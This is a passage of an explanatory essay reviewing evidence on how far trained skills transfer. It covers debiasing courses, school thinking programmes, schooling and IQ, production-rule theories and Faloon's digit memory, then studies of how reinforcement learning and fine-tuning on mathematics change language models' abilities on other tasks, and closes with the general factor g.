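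| Rule | Trained, end of course | Comparison, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Comparison, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation does not prove cause | 2.32 | 4.26 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 2.04 | 4.86 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Ignore costs that cannot be recovered | 1.54 | 5.38 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Compare an option with its alternatives | 2.39 | 5.45 | 2.32 | 4.95 |

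The fifth rule concerned the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land heads after a run of tails. Training made no clear difference on this rule, probably because most students already got the question right. Trained students still gave two sound arguments most of the credit they deserved, so training had not simply made them dismiss every argument.

The effects were very large but faded unevenly. The gap for extreme results shrank from 2.8 points to 1.1, while the gap for comparing alternatives hardly changed. However, the students had chosen their own courses, only 28 of the 113 trained students took the last test, and one of the researchers taught the course. Each test had one question per rule, always in the same format, so students may have learned to recognise that kind of question. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these results whether the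 rules help in other settings.

Demanding study does not automatically improve reasoning. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, examined graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and about whether a comparison was fair, but training in chemistry did not. Chemistry is no easier, but chemists can usually control their experiments well enough not to need the statistical habits of psychologists and doctors, who constantly deal with people who vary for many unknown reasons. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a research review, similarly reports that social-science undergraduates improved more in statistical reasoning during college than students of the humanities or natural sciences.

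The same seems to be true of learning to program. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, the psychologist Daniel Willingham discusses pooled results in which programming lessons modestly improved mathematics, spatial skills, reasoning and creative thinking, but not literacy. He thinks the gains came from concepts that programming shares with those skills. If he is right, learning to program will help with other tasks to the extent that they use the same concepts.

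### Thinking-skills courses in schools

The most ambitious attempt to teach thinking as a school subject took place in Venezuela, whose government appointed a minister for the development of human intelligence in 1979. In *Teaching Thinking Skills*, Richard Herrnstein and colleagues (1986) evaluated a year-long course for seventh-graders in reasoning, the careful use of language, problem-solving, decision-making and inventive thinking. Several hundred pupils took the course, with a similar number in comparison classes.

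Pupils on the course gained most on tests written to match the lessons. They also gained around 0.4 standard deviations more than pupils who didn't take it on a general test of school ability, but only about 0.1 more on a figure-pattern test designed to depend little on schooling. As with memory training, the gains were smaller on tests less similar to what the course had taught. But the gain on the school-ability test is much larger than any memory training has produced outside memory. Whole classes rather than individual pupils received the course, which makes it harder to separate its effect from differences between schools and teachers. The evaluation ended with the school year, so nobody knows whether the pupils kept their advantage.

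Later reviews were encouraging. EPPI-Centre's *Thinking skills meta-analysis* pooled 29 studies of thinking-skills programmes and reported an average effect size of about 0.6, both on tests of reasoning and on school subjects. But it included studies with as few as 11 pupils, and small published studies tend to overestimate effects.

One programme seemed to produce the far transfer that memory training had not. In Britain, Philip Adey and Michael Shayer developed Cognitive Acceleration through Science Education, a set of about 30 science lessons spread over two years, starting at age 11 or 12. In the lessons, pupils saw results that contradicted their expectations and discussed how they had reached their answers. Adey and Shayer reported that, two or three years after the lessons ended, some of the groups did better in national examinations in science, mathematics and English. Science lessons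 teach little that is useful in an English exam, so the result suggested that the pupils had become better learners.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for independent trials in schools, later tested an updated version of the programme in about 50 secondary schools. It found no improvement in science by the end of the two years. The trial ended before the examinations, so it can't rule out a delayed benefit in English. But it would be odd for science lessons to improve pupils' English a few years later without first improving their science.

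Philosophy for Children, in which primary-school pupils discuss questions such as whether it is ever right to lie, had a similar history. In an early trial in 48 English schools, pupils who took part made about two months' extra progress in reading and mathematics. Critics pointed out that those pupils had started behind the others, so some of their catching up might have happened anyway. The foundation then paid for a trial in 198 schools, which found no effect on reading.

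Large school trials can succeed when researchers test what the lessons taught. Allen Nsangi and colleagues (2017) ran a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools with more than 10,000 children. Children in some of the schools learned how to judge claims about medical treatments, for example by asking whether anyone had compared people who took a medicine with similar people who did not. Afterwards, 69 per cent of them passed a test of that skill, compared with 27 per cent in the other schools. In the English trials, researchers looked instead for a benefit in ordinary schoolwork and did not find one.

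### Schooling as the largest dose

Ten or more years of school provide far more training than any of these courses. People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but clever children also tend to stay longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled studies that could separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. They had 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and used three kinds of comparison.

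| Comparison | IQ points gained per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with the same IQ in childhood who then had more or less schooling | 1.2 |
| People just before and after a law changed the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The average was about 3.4 points. The last comparison probably gives the highest figure because it tests children while they are still at school, soon after the extra year. The estimate from changes in the law is the most relevant to whether schooling has a lasting effect, since many of those people took the tests as adults. Even 2 points a year is more than weeks of memory exercises have produced, and there was no clear sign that the benefit disappeared with age.

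An IQ test adds up results from several kinds of task, such as defining words, doing arithmetic and completing patterns. Schooling might raise IQ scores by improving a general ability that helps with all of these tasks, or by teaching vocabulary, arithmetic and test-taking separately.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) tested whether education raises general ability or only particular skills, using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of different tests at about 70. If education had raised general ability, people with more schooling should have done better on each test in proportion to how strongly it depends on that ability. The data better fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly and did not affect general ability. The study covers only one group of people and its result depends on the statistical model, but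 other evidence agrees with it.

In Sweden, nearly all young men used to take intelligence tests for military service at about 18. The test date was close to random, so some had spent more days in school than others of the same age. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues (2015) found that an extra 180 days of school, about one school year, raised scores on tests of vocabulary and technical knowledge by around 0.2 standard deviations, but did not raise scores on tests of logic and spatial reasoning. Amy Finn and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern among 1,367 pupils in Boston. Some schools were considerably better than others at raising marks in state examinations, but had almost no effect on working memory, processing speed or fluid intelligence.

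However, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on fluid tests as well as knowledge tests. The Swedish and Boston studies also compared pupils who were all receiving a good deal of schooling, so neither shows how having no schooling would affect a child's reasoning. The first years of school may improve reasoning more than the last. Among pupils who already get a good deal of schooling, gains in separate skills explain the evidence on extra schooling better than a rise in general ability does.

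### Better learning or useful knowledge

Most of what people gained in these experiments is knowledge they can apply in many fields. Someone who understands that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones can use the idea in medicine, sport and investing, but will not learn Spanish any faster. The debiasing experiments measured how well people judged a problem, and none of them taught trained and untrained people a new subject to see who learned it faster. The thinking-skills trials came closer to testing learning ability, because progress in ordinary schoolwork partly reflects how well pupils learn, but the large English trials found no benefit.

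Some knowledge does make people better learners. A child who can read can learn about volcanoes or the Roman Empire without a teacher, so schooling improves learning even if it never raises fluid intelligence. Study techniques can also help in many subjects. John Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten of them and rated two as highly useful: testing oneself on the material and spreading study over several sessions. Rereading and highlighting, which many students prefer, were among the lowest rated.

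A student who replaces rereading with self-testing has improved their learning ability, even in subjects unlike those they already know. But as with the optimising compiler, the improvement happens only once, because remembering more of a chemistry textbook doesn't lead the student to a still better way of studying.

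## Skills are learned in specific pieces

In nearly all the training experiments, people improved at the task they practised and improved less at tasks that differed more from it. The oldest explanation is that practice builds particular pieces of skill rather than strengthening a general power such as memory or attention, so it helps with another task only if that task uses some of the same pieces.

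### From shared elements to small mental steps

Teachers once justified Latin and geometry by claiming that hard study strengthens the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested that idea with nearly identical tasks. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, until they were considerably faster. Before and after practising, they also marked words containing other pairs of letters, such as i and t. If they had improved a general power of observation, nearly all of the gain should have carried over to the other pairs, but much of it did not. Accuracy rose most for s with p and for e with r, pairs that share a letter with the practised one.

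Another person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. The time needed to mark a set of pages fell from 617 to 431 seconds, and errors fell from 22 to 11. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell only slightly, from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

These experiments were rough, as Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged. Eight people who took three of the tests twice with no practice in between also got faster, so some of the trained group's gain in speed on new letters probably came from repeating the test, which would make the true transfer even smaller than it looked.

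They explained that practice on one task improves another only where the two have identical elements, such as looking out for the letter s. The National Academies' *Transfer*, an American review of research on training, points out that this explanation does not define "element". If researchers decide which elements two tasks share only after seeing whether practice transferred, no result can disprove the theory.

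The psychologist John Anderson made the idea testable by defining an element as a production rule, an instruction of the form "if this is the situation, do that". *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory* (Anderson and Schunn, 2000) gives an example from adding 534 and 248 on paper. If the goal is to add two digits in a column, and the child knows their sum, the child writes that sum in the column. Other rules deal with carrying, and the child also needs facts such as 3 + 4 = 7. On this theory, being good at arithmetic means having many such rules and facts, and each needs its own practice. In one experiment the paper describes, people had to use a rule as many as 40 times before it became reliable.

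Mark Singley and Anderson used production rules to predict transfer between three text editors. They wrote 107 rules that together could operate all three. Some rules applied to every editor, some to two and some to only one. They predicted that people who had learned one editor would learn another faster the more rules the two shared, and the National Academies review reports that the results strongly supported this.

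Rules also explain some odd failures of transfer. When people practise working out what code in the programming language LISP does, they get better at working out other LISP code, but not at writing it. Practice at writing LISP does not help people work out what code does, either. Both tasks use the same knowledge of LISP, but different situations should trigger the rules for each task.

People sometimes learn individual answers instead of a general rule. The National Academies review describes an experiment in which people checked sums such as A + 2 = C, where the answer is the letter two places further on. At first, each extra place added 486 milliseconds to their response time, as if they were counting through the alphabet. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 sums each, it added only 45 milliseconds. When the sums switched to ten new letters, people slowed down almost to where they had started.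 They had memorised answers for the letters they practised and had hardly improved at counting through the alphabet.

People transferred more skill between text editors than production rules predicted. Two of the three editors worked line by line, and the third used the whole screen. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, notes that the shared rules accounted for 33 per cent transfer between the line editors and the screen editor, while people showed 62 per cent.

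To solve this, Taatgen broke the rules into much smaller steps. Each step either compares two items of information or copies an item from one place in the mind to another. Suppose someone has to press a key with their ring finger when they see the letter C. They check that something has appeared, use it to search memory, check that they have retrieved an answer and send that answer to the hand. None of these steps is specific to letters or fingers. With practice, people join steps that often occur together into larger units, which they can reuse in other tasks. Naming a country from its flag takes almost the same sequence, except that the answer goes to the voice.

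This model fits the text-editor results better than whole production rules do. The same sequences of small steps appear in many places in the models of the three editors, including the screen editor, according to *PRIMs Cognitive Architecture*, a University of Groningen page about Taatgen's software.

The model also allows some far transfer, because tasks that look nothing alike can share steps for keeping track of a goal. Taatgen used it to reproduce experiments in which practice at switching between tasks improved performance on unrelated tests of attention. Pooled results on memory training suggest that such benefits are rare or very small, at least in adults. This may be because adults have already practised the most widely useful steps for decades, so the steps they still have to learn are mostly specific ones. Taatgen mentions a study in which extra practice at simple addition did little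 for longer sums, apparently because the participants were already so good at it.

### New routines for unusual memory tasks

Susan Gathercole and colleagues (2019), in *Working Memory Training Involves Learning New Skills*, applied a similar idea to memory exercises. People are already well practised at keeping a short list of words in mind by repeating it silently. But recalling a list backwards, or doing sums between the items, requires a new routine. On this view, training teaches the routine without increasing memory capacity, and the routine helps only with tasks that have the same structure.

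Gathercole and colleagues reanalysed earlier trials and found transfer mainly between tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of backward recall. Transfer was weaker for simple lists of words or digits, where people would not have needed a new routine. Children with higher fluid intelligence benefited more, which suggests that building a routine draws on general ability but does not add to it.

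Fu and colleagues found signs that updating practice helps with span tasks more than the reverse, which they see as a difficulty for theories of this kind. Two tasks are equally similar whichever one people practise, so similarity alone doesn't explain why transfer would be greater in one direction. Counting the pieces each task uses may explain it. If an updating task uses ten pieces and a span task uses four of the same ones, updating practice covers everything the span task needs, while span practice covers only four of the ten pieces the updating task needs.

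### How one student learned to remember 79 digits

Most memory training lasts only a few weeks, but one student's case makes it less likely that its narrow results are simply due to too little practice. In the late 1970s, Steve Faloon spent more than 230 hours in a laboratory listening to random digits and repeating them back. When he got a list right, the next one was a digit longer. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase wrote with him, reports that his memory span rose from 7 digits, about average, to 79.

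Faloon was a keen long-distance runner who knew many race times. When he heard 3, 4, 9, 2, he thought of 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, so he had one thing to remember instead of four. He turned many of the digits that didn't make a plausible time into ages, so 893 became 89.3, a very old man. Later he arranged these groups into larger groups, so he knew where in the list each one belonged.

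After he had practiced for about three months, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits. He could remember about six, no more than an untrained person. He couldn't convert letters into race times, so his knowledge of running didn't help. His scheme for arranging groups might have worked with letters, but he had no quick way to make the groups. He would have needed a new code, based on something he knew about letters, and many more hours of practice.

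His skill did extend to other memory tests with digits, on which he equalled people who had trained their memories all their lives. The shared-elements theory predicts this, since he could use the same code on those tests. He is only one person, and he took the letter test well before his training ended. But his memory for digits had already improved several times over by then, and a general improvement of close to that size would have been obvious.

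### Failing to notice that a known solution applies

People can also have the right piece and not use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told participants about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined with explosives that only a large force will set off, so he splits his army into small groups that take separate roads and meet at the fortress. Participants then had to work out how a surgeon could use radiation to destroy a patient's stomach tumour. Radiation strong enough to destroy the tumour would also burn the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

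Only a few participants used the story to solve the problem, according to Taatgen. The National Academies review adds that such transfer was rare unless the researchers hinted that the story was relevant. Since a hint was enough to help people apply the story, they must have understood and remembered it but not thought of it at the right time.

In terms of production rules, people had stored the solution under too narrow a condition, something like "if an army has to capture a fortress". The National Academies review concludes that learners usually have to see several different cases and notice what the cases have in common, or have a teacher point it out. This may be why the critical-thinking course had such large effects, since the teacher kept reminding students of an easy case when they went wrong on a harder one.

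People can sometimes reuse a skill without noticing that it applies. In another study that Taatgen describes, people who learned to control a ball bouncing between two elastic bands then did better at stabilising the population of a city. They seem to have reused some of what they learned about the ball's motion without consciously comparing the two tasks. Even so, the fortress experiment shows that having a useful skill and selecting it are separate problems, and both matter for AI.

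### Language models trained only on mathematics

A language model also learns from particular examples, so it could easily have the same limit. The closest equivalent to the human experiments is training an already capable model in one subject and testing it on others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights. They trained it on mathematics problems in two ways. One was fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which they trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. The other was RL, in which they rewarded the model for correct final answers.

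The researchers then tested the models on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical questions) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. To measure how much of the gain carried over, they devised a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the original score. Averaging these gains over a group of tests gives ΔR for that group, and the index is

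Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(other tasks) ÷ ΔR(mathematics).

If mathematics scores rise by 50 per cent on average and coding scores by 20 per cent, the index for coding is 40. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics but got worse at the other tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100, followed by the index. The fine-tuned model learned from demonstrations that included the stronger model's long reasoning.

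| | Before training | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | Trained with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Index, other reasoning | – | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Index, tasks needing little reasoning | – | −41.2 | 29.3 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list, although their own table prints it as 60.0.

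Most of the apparent far transfer in the RL model's index of nearly 80 comes from a single planning test, on which its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The index measures gains relative to the starting score, so a very low starting score has an enormous effect. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15 for RL and about zero for fine-tuning. The low starting score is also doubtful, because the same pretrained model scored 54.3 on the planning test in a later study.

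The remaining improvement is still greater than what people get from memory training. The RL model practised only mathematics, yet its coding score rose from 29.7 to 40.6. But coding and mathematics are more alike than they seem, because working in careful steps and checking the result helps in both. On medical questions, the model's score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2.

The evidence that RL transfers more than fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence for how much it transfers. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models of different sizes and designs, and those trained with RL consistently carried over more of their mathematical gains to other tasks than fine-tuned models did. The fine-tuned models often lost abilities they had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

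A likely reason is that a model trained with RL practises on its own solutions, so it can improve while staying close to the way it already works. A fine-tuned model has to copy another model's solutions word by word, including habits irrelevant to getting the answer right. Huan and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing the models before and after training. On mathematics problems, RL mostly changed how readily the model used words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning also changed how readily it used many irrelevant words. On the researchers' scale, the model's internal activity on mathematics questions shifted by an average of 8.5 with RL and 19.2 with fine-tuning.

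### The same training can help one model and harm another

In a later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that RL can cause forgetting too. They gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
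|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and competition mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Coding | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Across 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On some tests, including planning and tool use, one model improved while the other got worse. Fine-tuning on demonstrations was again worse, lowering Gemma's score on all 14 tests and Qwen's on ten.

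Some of this forgetting is the loss of a good habit more than the loss of knowledge. In one test of tool use, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls from a database. Before training, it made the correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, but then prompted for the result, generated made-up exchanges with the database and repeated the request several times, so it failed the test. Continuing until the problem is solved is useful in mathematics, but this test required the model to make one request and wait.

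Cheng and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by separating the selection of a strategy from its execution. In their theory, a pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies and some probability of using each one on a given problem, and RL changes these probabilities but adds no new strategies.

Suppose that before training, the model would choose strategy A for a particular problem with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. It then trains on three mathematics problems, all equally similar to that one. B and C both solve all three, while A solves only two. In the theory, a strategy gets credit for each training problem it solves, and more credit if that problem resembles the new one, so B and C each get three units and A gets two. If training goes on for long enough, with only a tiny penalty for departing from the original model, the model ends up using only the strategies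 with the most credit, B and C.

A therefore disappears, although it was the most probable strategy and often worked. B and C keep their original proportions of 3 to 2, so their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. In general, the chance of choosing a working strategy after training is the total original probability of the surviving strategies that work, divided by the total original probability of all surviving strategies. If only B works on the new problem, this chance is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The table shows this case and three others, assuming that the model carries out each strategy without mistakes.

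| Strategies that work on the new problem | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only C | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only A | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model has learned no new strategy in any of these cases. Its success rises or falls depending on which strategies the training problems favour, which the new problem needs, and which the model preferred at the start. Shorter training would make A less likely but would not eliminate it.

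The theory also explains why fine-tuning on a stronger model's demonstrations causes more forgetting than RL. RL rewards any strategy that produces a correct answer, so the smaller model keeps using both B and C. Fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies the stronger model used. If the stronger model always used B, the smaller model will learn to use B every time and fail on any problem that needs A or C.

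To check whether strategies shift in this way, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before RL and 16 more after it, then used another language model to group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the original model sorted the numbers and searched them efficiently in eight answers, compared every pair in six and used a third method in two. After training, it used the efficient search in all 16.

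However, 12.7 per cent of the answers after training used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods could be new, or the original model could have used them too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts. Larger samples do not completely rule out the second explanation. On one geometry problem, the original model failed 1,024 times out of 1,024, and the trained model succeeded 24 times. But a model with a success rate of almost 0.3 per cent could still fail that many times in a row by chance.

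Testing a model with many attempts per problem also shows what it loses in training. On a set of 30 competition problems, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 per cent, but the number of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. On a similar set from the following year, that number rose from 23 to 25. Each change is only two problems, so neither is good evidence of a general trend. On a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

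The theory shows that a model can improve at subjects it has not practised without acquiring a new strategy. In the theory, RL resembles the hint in the fortress experiment, since both make a learner more likely to use something it already has. The theory can't show that RL never creates a strategy, because it assumes a fixed library.

### How broad pretraining changes the limit

If much of the transfer comes from choosing better among existing strategies, it should be greatest in subjects where pretraining has already supplied good ones. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern like this in Qwen models trained separately on six kinds of reasoning, with 3,000 examples of each. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining text, when they trained on other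 subjects. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting the output of a program only when they practised those tasks directly.

Training on coding did not make the model meaningfully better at predicting what a program will output, even though both tasks require understanding code. Similarly, people in the LISP experiments who practised working out what code does did not get better at writing it.

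The amount of pretraining may not fully explain the pattern, because mathematics, coding and science problems may also have more in common with each other than with puzzles and tables. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about each subject and then give them the same RL.

Choosing training problems of suitable difficulty improved the model's performance in the subject it practised but reduced transfer to other subjects. One might expect the opposite from the tentative finding that more demanding memory exercises improve a wider range of abilities in people.

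Adults also know a great deal before they start training, so prior knowledge alone cannot explain why these models transfer what they learn more than people do. Part of the reason may be that a newly pretrained model often does not answer questions in the form a test requires. In the study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematics training raised Qwen's score on questions about a conversation from 11.8 to 53.6. Mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught Qwen to understand conversations, so it probably learned to give answers in a usable form.

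This kind of gain is real, but a model can make it only once. Gemma, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, started with better habits, and its scores fell on most of the tests outside mathematics. But like the other model, it improved on questions about a conversation, and the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Developers can also get round the limit by training on more subjects. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, the model scored 30.2 per cent on a set of programming-contest problems, compared with 23.6 after mathematics alone, and 46.2 per cent on one mathematics competition, compared with 33.1. But its tool use, which neither set of problems covered, remained below its original level. Much of the breadth gained this way comes from practising each subject, not from transfer.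 A developer can add another subject to a model's training far more easily than a person can take up another field.

Learning in specific pieces therefore limits AI systems as well as people, but less severely. Training on a narrow skill can improve a model's work across the many subjects that pretraining covered, because the model can apply the same better habits to all of them. The improvement spreads much less to unfamiliar kinds of problem, and the training can damage abilities that depend on different habits. These experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion weights and fairly short training, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

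The limit would matter for an AI system that practised only AI research. Such a system might become more careful and persistent in every subject it already knew, but those gains would shrink as it chose its best strategies more reliably. To improve further, it would need new strategies or new knowledge. None of these studies tested whether a model trained on mathematics also learns chemistry from fewer examples, which would be the clearest sign that its learning ability had improved.

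## Whether there is a single general ability to raise

People and language models learn skills in pieces, but some general ability might still help them learn every piece. If so, memory exercises failed only because they don't raise that ability, and some other training might. Alternatively, "general intelligence" may only summarise separate abilities, as a price index summarises prices without controlling them. When bread gets more expensive, the index rises, but shoes cost the same as before.

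### How psychologists extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since found the same in many populations. As Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Versions of this dimension extracted from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests makes little difference.

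Psychologists work out this general factor, known as g, from the correlations alone. Suppose people take tests of figure patterns, vocabulary and arithmetic. The simplest model treats each score as a contribution from g plus a part specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the specific parts are unrelated, multiplying any two loadings gives the correlation between those tests:

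- figure patterns and vocabulary: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- figure patterns and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers start with the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve figure patterns and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared, so the loading for figure patterns is 0.8. With more than three tests, usually no set of loadings fits exactly, so a computer finds the set that fits most closely.

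Researchers can't measure g directly, so they estimate it from a weighted sum of the test scores. With these loadings and all scores in standard deviations, the best weights are about 0.52 for figure patterns, 0.32 for vocabulary and 0.22 for arithmetic. If someone who is average on all three tests is coached until their figure-pattern score rises by one standard deviation, their estimated g rises by 0.52, or almost 8 points on an IQ scale, even though they are no better at vocabulary or arithmetic.

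If g had risen by 0.5, we would expect gains of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 on the three tests. A higher total score therefore isn't enough to show that general ability has improved. The gains also have to be proportional to the tests' loadings on g, and in the Scottish study of schooling and IQ they were not.

### What could produce the factor

The simplest explanation of g is that it has one underlying cause. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. If they are right, training that strengthens the cause should raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading, and training that doesn't affect it should produce only narrow gains. The experiments on people mostly produced narrow gains, which is compatible with a real general ability that practice can't change, much as basketball practice improves someone's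 game without making them taller.

Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that g can appear without any such cause. In their mathematical model, abilities help each other grow during childhood. A child who reads well learns more facts, for example, and the facts make the next book easier. Each ability has its own limit, which it would reach without help from the others, and these limits are unrelated to each other.

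With only two abilities, A and B, their final levels might be

A = a + 0.2B and B = b + 0.2A,

where a and b are the separate limits. Raising a by 10 points raises A by 10.4 and B by 2.1. Across a population, people with a high A will tend to have a high B even though a and b are uncorrelated. On this account some transfer should occur, but it should take time and be greatest in children, whose abilities are still growing. The training also has to raise the limit. If it only pushes A above its usual level for a while, A sinks back and B gains nothing lasting. The German first-graders who trained their working memory fit this account, because their lead in geometry and reading grew over the following year. The large English trials of thinking lessons don't fit it so well.

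Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) proposed instead that tests correlate because they use overlapping processes. In a simplified version, if two tests each depend on ten equally important, unrelated processes and share six of them, their scores will correlate at 0.6. Kovacs and Conway think processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind are involved in nearly all tests, so a weakness there limits performance even when someone has the specific knowledge a question needs. Strengthening those processes should therefore help with many more tasks than strengthening a specialised one.

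Memory training was in effect an attempt to strengthen the widely shared processes. Its failure would count against Kovacs and Conway's explanation if the exercises had strengthened those processes. But people may only have learned routines for the exercises, so the training results don't settle which explanation of g is right. The explanations have different implications for AI design. If general ability has one cause, a designer who found its counterpart in a machine could improve everything at once. If it comes from abilities that strengthen one another or from overlapping processes, the designer has many parts to improve, some more useful than others.

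### Whether some people learn everything faster

Test scores mostly reflect what people can already do. If people also differ in a general learning ability, those who improve quickly at one task should improve quickly at others. In *The Ability to Learn* (1946), the American psychologist Herbert Woodrow argued that they don't. In the practice experiments he reviewed, people's gains on different tasks hardly correlated with each other or with intelligence.

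However, gains are hard to measure accurately, because a gain is the difference between two scores and luck affects both. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance in each score reflects real differences between people, and scores before and after practice correlate at 0.7. By a standard formula, the share of the variance in gains that reflects real differences is then (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or one third. Even if people's real gains on two such tasks correlated perfectly, their measured gains would correlate at only 0.33. People who start with high scores also have less room to improve, which can hide a link between gains and intelligence. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2009) later found that people who were quicker to learn arbitrary associations did tend to have higher intelligence scores, even after allowing for working memory and processing speed.

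Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) studied learning speed using far more data and found that it hardly differs between students. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students using educational software for mathematics, science, languages and computing. The statistical model gives each student a starting level and a rate of improvement per attempt, as Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. The table shows how many attempts students needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy on a typical skill.

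| Students compared by | Lower quarter (25th percentile) | Upper quarter (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | about 13 attempts | about 4 attempts |
| Learning rate | about 8 attempts | about 7 attempts |

Koedinger and colleagues called this an "astonishing regularity". Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found the same pattern in more than 15,000 students, and *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) found it in 7,161. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which used 612,000 interactions with college chemistry software, is closer to an experiment on transfer. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on chemistry topics that needed it, but they learned those topics at nearly the same rate as other students.

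Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the model leaves out what students learn from the lesson before the practice questions. A student who understands the lesson at once gets the first questions right, so fast learning shows up in the model as high starting knowledge.

Lee and colleagues found another problem when they refitted the model to 26 of the original 27 data sets. Students had made from a handful to several hundred attempts at a skill. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through hundreds of attempts is flatter than one through the first ten. Keeping only the first ten attempts raised the estimated spread in learning rates by a median of 118 per cent but barely changed the spread in starting knowledge.

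The effect can be large enough to reverse the finding. In one college language course, Lee and colleagues estimated the spread in learning rates separately for short and long runs of practice. In the short runs, the spread was so wide that differences in speed would matter as much as differences in starting knowledge after about seven attempts. In the long runs, that would take about 23 attempts. How much students differ in learning speed is therefore still uncertain.

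Neither analysis answers Woodrow's question. The model uses one learning rate per student for all the skills in a course, so it can't show whether someone who learns geometry quickly also learns French quickly. If people do all learn at similar speeds, that may be because their brains are alike, which would not limit a learner built differently.

### The general factor across language models

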